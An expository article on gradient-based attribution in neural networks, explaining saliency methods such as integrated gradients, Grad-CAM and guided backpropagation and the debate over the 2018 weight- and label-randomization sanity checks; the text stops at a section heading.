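# Gradient attribution in neural networks: the saliency sanity checks and the return in circuit tracing

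## What gradient attribution computes

Gradient attribution methods use derivatives to estimate how much each part of a neural network's input, or of the network itself, contributed to a particular output. The result, called an attribution, is one number for each part. When the parts are the pixels of an image, researchers usually display the numbers as a picture called a saliency map, in which the pixels with large values stand out.

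Researchers developed most of the basic techniques between 2013 and 2017 for image classifiers. Their reputation fell after Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that replacing the network's weights with random numbers hardly changed some popular maps. From 2023, researchers returned to gradients as a fast way to trace computation inside language models, using largely the same formulas.

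### A network as a function

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Training sets the weights θ, often millions or billions of numbers, which then stay fixed. The function applies a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. In image networks that function is usually the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

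An image classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution usually starts from a logit because a drop in the "cat" logit alone can raise the probability of "dog".

The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and produces all the derivatives in a single backward pass, however many inputs there are. Much of the appeal of gradient attribution is that it requires so little computation.

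### Sensitivity and contribution

An output's sensitivity to an input is different from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor began with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses their ranking by sensitivity. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, makes the same distinction and reserves the word "saliency" for contribution. In common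 usage, "saliency map" covers pictures of both kinds.

The plain gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to each input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to a large image classifier. They took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest value among the colour channels. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. Although a deep network is far from linear, a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights.

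Gradient × input measures contribution. It multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has gradient (3, −2) at every point. At the input (2, 1), gradient × input is (6, −2), which sums to 4, the value of f there. Attributions have the sum property when they add up to the change in output from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where f is zero, so the change in output is also 4.

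Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value zero always receives an attribution of zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The product can also show edges from the photograph that are absent from the gradient.

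### Ablation and integrated gradients

The direct way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and see how the output changes, which is called ablation. Removing a part means setting it to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and running the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of photographs and recorded the classifier's output. Ablation also works on activations inside the network. In the linear example, it gives the same contributions as gradient × input. Setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 4 to −2, a contribution of 6, and setting x₂ to zero takes it from 4 to 6, a contribution of −2.

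In a nonlinear network, gradient × input only estimates the effect of ablation, by extending the slope at the actual input in a straight line to zero. One backward pass gives the estimate for every part, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. Ancona and colleagues cite a removal method that could take hours for a single image.

The straight line can miss badly where the function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. Gradient × input therefore assigns nothing to the only input there is, although that input raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the difference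 between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. Integrated gradients has the sum property for practically any network, because integrating the gradient along a path from baseline to input gives the whole change in output. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the change in output. For the linear function, the gradient is constant along the path, so the result is again (6, −2).

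A product of two inputs shows further differences between the methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, uses f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as its running example. The table includes it with the other two functions, all with a baseline of zero.

| | 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output from baseline | 4 | 1 | 1 |
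| Gradient | (3, −2) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (6, −2) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Ablation, one input at a time | (6, −2) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, −2) | 1 | (½, ½) |

Removing either factor of the product reduces the output from 1 to 0, so ablation assigns 1 to each factor, for a total of twice the output. Integrated gradients splits the 1 evenly, but the split depends on the baseline, and each split is correct for its own baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline to (1, 0), the attribution becomes (0, 1) because only x₂ now differs between baseline and input.

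Refining the formula does not remove this difficulty. Ancona and colleagues compared a set of methods that includes all those in the table except the plain gradient. They proved that none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly, in which case they all agree. A single number per input cannot record how inputs act together. How much this matters depends on the network. In a small digit classifier, they found that gradient × input was close to one-at-a-time ablation. In Inception v3, a large image classifier, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether an input raised or lowered the score.

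### Three methods for clearer pictures

Raw gradient maps of image classifiers look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues traced one pixel's derivatives while they changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the derivatives swung sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise ε to the image, computes the gradient map, and averages the maps of n such copies:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂x (x + εₖ)

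Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, and on the linear example it returns (3, −2) at any level of noise.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The activations of that layer form a stack of small grids Aᵏ, 14 by 14 in the networks they mainly used, and each grid records where in the image some learned visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions in a grid to get one weight αₖ for that grid, and then combines the grids:

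ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The outer ReLU discards regions that count against the class, leaving a coarse heat map that software enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU unit if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, and blocks it otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition: the gradient that arrives from the layer above must also be positive. If R is that arriving gradient and z the unit's input, the rule is

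pass R if z > 0 and R > 0; otherwise pass 0.

The pictures are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient. A variant of the linear example shows the difference. The function 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) equals 3x₁ − 2x₂ whenever both inputs are positive, so its gradient at (2, 1) is again (3, −2), but guided backpropagation gives (3, 0). It would also give (3, 0) if the weight on x₂ were −20 instead of −2, so the attribution stays the same even when the effect of x₂ on the output is ten times larger. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two techniques as Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the sharp map by the coarse one, pixel by pixel.

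### The parts of a transformer

The formulas also work when xᵢ is an activation inside the network instead of a pixel. Backpropagation gives the derivative of an output with respect to any such activation, and multiplying that derivative by the activation gives an attribution for that part of the network. The later work on language models, which studies transformers, relies on this.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector, often of thousands of numbers, at each token's position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at a position is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, of the token's initial representation and everything the layers have added since. A matrix converts the final vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the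 probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately: a matrix multiplies the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's dimension. Most models normalize the vector before each attention and MLP layer, rescaling it to a standard size.

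An experimenter ablates a head by replacing the vector it adds to the residual stream with zero or with that vector's average over many prompts. Activation patching is similar, but the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt.

The nonlinear parts of a transformer are the attention patterns, the normalization and the nonlinear function inside the MLP layers. If an analyst fixes the attention patterns and the normalization's rescaling factors at their values on one prompt, every path through the network that avoids the MLP layers is linear. Gradient × activation is exact along these paths, just as it is for 3x₁ − 2x₂.

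### What saliency maps were for by 2018

The first practical use of gradient maps was locating objects in images. Simonyan and colleagues converted the maps into bounding boxes and entered them in a 2013 localisation contest. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error of 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on object locations.

Researchers then took up the more ambitious aim of debugging models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The training photographs, taken from an image search, showed mostly male doctors and female nurses. After the team balanced the set, accuracy on new images rose from 82 to 90 percent. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs,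 hoping that specialists could use the attributions to decide borderline cases. They also noticed that a chemistry model gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues list other hopes from the period, including that explanations might help satisfy regulators.

All of these uses assume that a map depends on what the network has learned, but the evidence for that was largely visual. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with the effects of covering patches of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The agreement was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

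## The randomization tests of 2018 and their results

Adebayo and colleagues had no ground truth to check saliency maps against, so they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed its map again. A map useful for debugging has to depend on the network's weights, so it should change. If it stays the same, it is useless for debugging, even if it looks sensible.

The tests are based on the idea that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't change the method's output. An invariance counts against a method only if the task requires the output to change. This approach applies to any kind of explanation, and researchers later used it on features learned inside language models.

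### Randomizing weights and labels

For a linear function such as 3x₁ − 2x₂, the plain gradient is the list of weights, so it changes whenever they do. Whether a deep network's saliency map also changes with its weights has to be tested by experiment, and Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the layer that produces the logits with random draws and computed the map. They then did the same to the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights remained. In the second version, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

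The main network tested was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and the cascading randomization took 17 steps. The tests also covered a small convolutional network and an MLP on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

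The label test keeps the network's design but breaks the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of them. A network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared the new network's saliency maps with those from a network trained on the true labels, on the same test images. They give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. They ran this test only on the two small-image datasets.

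They used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels. The unsigned version takes absolute values first, so a pixel that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. The signed version distinguishes them. For the ImageNet maps they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in small windows, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

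### Results by method

The table summarizes the findings, including a later correction to the guided backpropagation result.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top down | Labels shuffled before training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, although SSIM stays high | Map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
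| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains and unsigned rank correlation stays high; signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost at once | Signs change, but the outline of the digit remains | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change from the upper layers; some distortion from the lower ones | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive | Fail |
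| Guided Grad-CAM | Reported as unchanged | No separate finding in the text | Fail |

SmoothGrad maps built on the plain gradient also changed substantially in the label test. Randomizing one layer at a time produced results similar to those of the cascade. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, whichever layer was randomized, and the shape of the object stayed visible in gradient × input and integrated gradients maps.

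Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the plain gradient did. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may give any two of them a high SSIM score.

The plain gradient depended on the weights throughout, and so did the signed values of gradient × input and integrated gradients. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of those two methods fell along the same curve as the plain gradient's. It would therefore overstate these results to say that attribution ignores the weights. But the outline of the object remained in the two methods' maps, and people notice the outline first. A user could easily mistake such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

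Guided backpropagation was the clearest failure, but a smaller one than first reported. Adebayo and colleagues originally wrote that its maps did not change at all, however much of the network they randomized. In one example, a trained Inception v4 and a fully random one gave virtually indistinguishable maps for an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age. An anonymous reviewer of the submitted paper had said that the Guided Grad-CAM maps appeared incorrect because they looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the guided backpropagation maps, which should not happen where Grad-CAM is zero. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed that a bug had kept both kinds of map from changing when the early layers were randomized. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example.

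In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the network's weights. It is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. The map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image, and they kept their overall conclusion.

### The input as a factor

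The mixed result for gradient × input and integrated gradients had already caused a dispute. Earlier that year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had claimed more broadly, in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Their only quantitative measure was the unsigned rank correlation. Even for the plain gradient, this correlation stayed fairly steady after an initial drop while they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3.

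Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper. They repeated the experiment on MNIST and traced the high correlation between their method's maps from the trained and randomized networks to two choices in the analysis. One was to discard the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0.

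The other choice was to include pixels whose attributions could not differ. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel receives exactly zero, whatever the weights are. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high unsigned rank correlation even if all their other values are random. With zeros in half of the positions, the correlation already exceeds 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, and levelled off at about 0.4.

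The remaining 0.4 also comes from the input. Once the gradient is effectively random, the map is the image multiplied by random numbers, so bright pixels still tend to get large absolute values. For example, suppose three pixels have values (0, 0.1, 1) and two unrelated gradients are (5, −2, 1) and (−3, 1, −2). The products are (0, −0.2, 1) and (0, 0.1, −2). Both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, so the unsigned rank correlation is 1. Ranking by signed value reverses the order from one map to the other, so the signed correlation is −1. Over the many pixels of a real image, random signs agree about as often as they disagree, so the signed correlation is near zero on average. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digit images by pairs of random vectors and found an average unsigned correlation of 0.424, which accounts for the plateau.

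For the conference paper, Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation and ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs. When they multiplied a photograph by random vectors, the photograph again dominated the product, even as the vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods multiplying by the input could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it often does in image classifiers. Their calibration against pure noise cannot detect this, because two maps can score far above zero just by sharing the same photograph as a factor.

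Integrated gradients has the sum property, so when randomization destroys the evidence for a class and the logit falls, the total attribution also falls. Sundararajan and Taly saw the totals approach zero. The pictures don't show this drop because plotting software usually rescales each map to fill the available range of colours, which makes a map with almost no total attribution look as vivid as the original. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled their maps, and argued that the sum property would not affect how people perceive them.

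Both sides therefore agreed on the measurements but disagreed about which ones mattered. The signed attribution values depend on the weights, but a picture of their absolute values mainly shows the photograph. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people usually look at the pictures, and they did not claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods least sensitive to randomization. The researchers warned of confirmation bias, because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird"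 even when the software that drew it had no access to the classifier.

To show how a gradient can produce edges without training, they analysed a network with one convolutional layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image x, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here w∗x is the grid of filter outputs. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 where the ReLU blocks it. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filter outputs, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights at those that are active:

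∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running over −1, 0 and 1

In a region of even brightness, the nine outputs are all active or all blocked, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some outputs are active and others are blocked, so the sum includes only some of the weights and the derivative differs from those of the surrounding pixels. The edge therefore appears in the gradient map for almost any filter.

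In a one-dimensional version, the filter adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour, and the image is the strip 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. Away from the ends, the filter's output is positive everywhere except at the last 1, where it is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and the ReLU blocks it. The derivative is 1 for interior pixels far from the step, 0 for the two pixels just before it and 2 for the one just after it, so the interior of the map is flat except around the step.

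It is unclear how much this example explains. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network does detect edges, so a map that shows them may be correct. Adebayo and colleagues said only that the same principle "perhaps" holds for stacked layers. The example also cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed where the plain gradient passed, because the two methods give identical maps for this network. The network sums its ReLU outputs with equal positive weights, so no negative gradient reaches a ReLU.

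### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient behave differently once the layer above has weights of both signs. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with many random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is explaining, while the plain gradient returns random noise.

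The argument can be followed on one small patch of the image, y. Let wᵢ be the i-th filter and vᵢ the weight that connects its output at that patch to the chosen logit. The ReLU is active only for filters with a positive product wᵢ · y. Up to a scale factor, the two methods send the following back to the patch:

gradient: Σ vᵢ wᵢ, over the active filters

guided backpropagation: Σ ReLU(vᵢ) wᵢ, over the active filters

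Random filters point in all directions equally often, and the active ones are the half that have a positive dot product with y. Averaging many active filters cancels their components perpendicular to y and leaves the direction of y. Guided backpropagation multiplies the filters by weights that are never negative, so their sum still points along y. Repeating this for every patch and putting the results back in place reconstructs the photograph. Only the weights vᵢ in the formula depend on the class, and their positive parts have the same average for every class, so the choice of class makes almost no difference. In the plain gradient, vᵢ is negative as often as positive, so the contributions along y also cancel.

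The reconstruction also depends on small filters, because recovering a short vector takes fewer random filters. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When they replaced the convolution with a fully connected layer, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

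In VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph when the weights were random. With trained weights, it recovered only some of that detail, because the learned convolutional filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, and drop patches that lack them. The resulting map contains information about which patches get through the convolutional layers, but hardly any about which class the network chose. Randomizing the final, fully connected layers barely changed the map, while randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred it, which agrees with the corrected result of Adebayo and colleagues.

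Nie and colleagues also tested the methods without randomizing anything. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, switching between two randomly chosen classes changed the gradient map much more than the guided backpropagation map.

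### Other modified backward rules

Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the chain rule with a different rule. Sixt and colleagues examined a wide range of these methods and found that almost all failed the weight test. The methods they examined included several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and divides it among the units of each layer in turn.

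The clearest case is a rule, common to several of these methods, that passes back only positive contributions. Each backward step then multiplies a vector by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) three times turns (1, 0) into (14, 13) and (0, 1) into (13, 14). The two vectors started at right angles and now point almost the same way. In a network with many layers, the map therefore comes out nearly the same whatever the top layers pass down. Those layers make the final decision between classes, but they can change only the map's overall scale, which disappears when software normalizes the picture.

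Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another large classifier, using 200 images. They fed two random vectors into the backward pass and compared their directions as they passed back through the layers. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, one LRP rule produced practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". They suggest that few people had noticed this because most images in the standard datasets show a single object. Guided backpropagation fails differently because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Their results for this method agree with those of Nie and colleagues.

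There were two exceptions, an LRP rule and DeepLIFT. The LRP rule keeps negative contributions and, in ReLU networks, equals gradient × input. DeepLIFT passes back finite differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two signs in DeepLIFT, it converged like the other methods, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence that discarding or isolating negative contributions causes the problem. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do not have this problem, although Sixt and colleagues add that they may have other limitations.

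Later work has kept the distinction between gradients and modified rules. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as a consequence of modified backpropagation and give guided backpropagation as the example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favorable to these methods, arguing that their maps represent the input information a network uses and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each pixel. Others have objected to the design of the test. For example, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that plain and guided backpropagation both pass when the task is changed.

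Adebayo and colleagues examined only two kinds of invariance, and they wrote that many other transformations deserved study. They hoped the paper would be a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

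## What a randomization test can and cannot show

Adebayo and colleagues' case against guided backpropagation rests on three assumptions. The first is that an explanation used for debugging must depend on the network's weights. The second is that a method does not depend on the weights if its map hardly changes when they are replaced with random numbers. The third is that the similarity measures detect the changes that matter. Critics have accepted the first assumption and disputed the other two.

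A method that fails the randomization test because it ignores the weights could still carry information about the architecture, since untrained convolutional networks already respond to images in a structured way. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged this, but they would use such a method only where knowing the architecture is enough, which rules out debugging a trained network.

### When both maps may be right

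Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that similar maps for a trained and a random network don't prove that a method is insensitive to the model. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network happens to represent the image well, the correct maps for both networks could highlight that digit, so even a perfect method could produce matching maps. ImageNet may have the same problem, because many of its photographs show a single centred object that matches the label.

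They treat this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses, so a similarity between maps may come from the images. Their correction averages the difference between the maps over all the tasks in which an image could occur:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of task t given the image. The 2018 test is the special case with only ordinary tasks, such as recognising digits.

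Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which they knew the correct map and expected a random network's map to differ from it:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 percent accuracy.
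- They paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from whichever picture belonged to a chosen group of five classes. A pretrained ResNet-18 classifier, fine-tuned on the pairs, reached about 77 percent.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all of them. For the espresso and the baboon, the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the pretrained network before fine-tuning marked both pictures. The evidence is mostly visual, since Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, but they knew in advance what the right map should look like.

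A defender of the original test has two replies. One is that Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that would make the early layers of the trained network differ from those of a random one. Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, as the erratum and the analysis by Nie and colleagues both found, so it can pass these tests and still ignore the upper layers, where the network decides between classes. The other reply is that the plain gradient's map changed in the 2018 experiments, on the same images and networks where guided backpropagation's map hardly changed. The choice of task alone cannot explain that difference, unless the gradient's map changed for some unrelated reason.

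### What randomizing from the top leaves intact

In their 2018 workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that low-level features dominate these explanations. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea to object to the test. Cascading randomization starts at the logits, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. If φ denotes these intact layers and g the randomized layers above them, the network computes g(φ(x)). When φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever g is. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization.

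One experiment kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized the remaining layers with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. For a photograph of a fish, the fish's outline stayed prominent in the maps. For a photograph of a golf ball, the ball and flagstick stayed prominent and the grass stayed irrelevant.

Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose a unit in the first randomized layer receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times every small one. The random weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the large activations make a positive total contribution to the unit, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most

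½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L))

With equal numbers of large and small activations and K = 10, this is about 3 percent. With nine small activations for every large one, it is about 9 percent. So the regions that activated the learned layers most are likely to dominate the random layers too. The bound covers only a single unit, but Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found them low.

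Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits remained correlated with their original values, and the LRP map barely changed. Since the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should have stayed similar. This argument applies to randomizing a single layer but is weaker against the cascade, which randomizes the final classification layer first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) that accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.1 percent, after that first step.

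That drop is also the best answer to Binder and colleagues. If a network at chance gives nearly the same map as a trained one, the map cannot explain why the trained network scored one class above another. It may still correctly show which regions reach the upper layers. Whether the similarity is a failure depends on which of these the user wants to know.

Randomizing a network from the bottom up destroys the learned features first. Hedström and colleagues compared this order with top-down randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell equally fast in both, but every method's map changed more in the bottom-up order. The methods' ranking changed only slightly. Even the maps from guided backpropagation, and from an LRP rule that had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, changed clearly. A top-down test is therefore harder to pass for a method meant to explain the choice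 of class.

### Why noise scores well

The plain gradient's map may have changed for a reason that has little to do with explaining the network. For two maps A and B, one of the factors in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0. Since a low score counts as a pass, pure noise does as well as any method whose maps are not negatively correlated. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for a normalized squared error.

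Suppose a method ignores the weights and returns a fixed pattern with variance 1, plus fresh noise with variance 3 each time. Two such maps have covariance 1 and variance 4 each, so the factor is about 2/8, or 0.25. Without the noise it would be 1. Similarly, a similarity score cannot distinguish noise in a deep network's gradients from a real response to the weights.

Binder and colleagues began their study because another kind of test had reversed the 2018 ranking. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This test doesn't settle the ranking either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred patches make an image unlike anything in the training data. And in a photograph of a single object,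 a map that merely outlines the object will highlight regions that matter to the prediction, so the confounding that Yona and Greenfeld described affects this test too.

The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, by replacing the weights of the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with random numbers. The maps before and after were nearly identical by rank correlation (about 1.00) and edge-histogram similarity (about 0.99), but considerably different by SSIM (0.45 to 0.56).

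### Text and the input factor

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to the similarity. They computed integrated gradients for an Inception classifier with and without the factor x − x′, and randomized the network ten times at each step of the cascade. Without the factor, SSIM was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step on.

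They then ran the test on BERT, a transformer that they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With or without the factor, the median cosine similarity between the attributions before and after randomization was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons. The vectors that represent tokens have no visible structure comparable to the outline of a bird. Also, they summed the attributions over each token's vector to get one number per token, so positive and negative values could cancel.

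They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of this contrast comes from using different measures: SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. On images, as in 2018, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero after the first step, with or without the factor, so the signed numbers behave alike in both domains. Text has no outline that can survive in a picture and mislead the reader. The study averages over only ten examples, but it bears directly on the later work with language models, which mostly uses the numbers rather than pictures of them.

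### Two repaired tests

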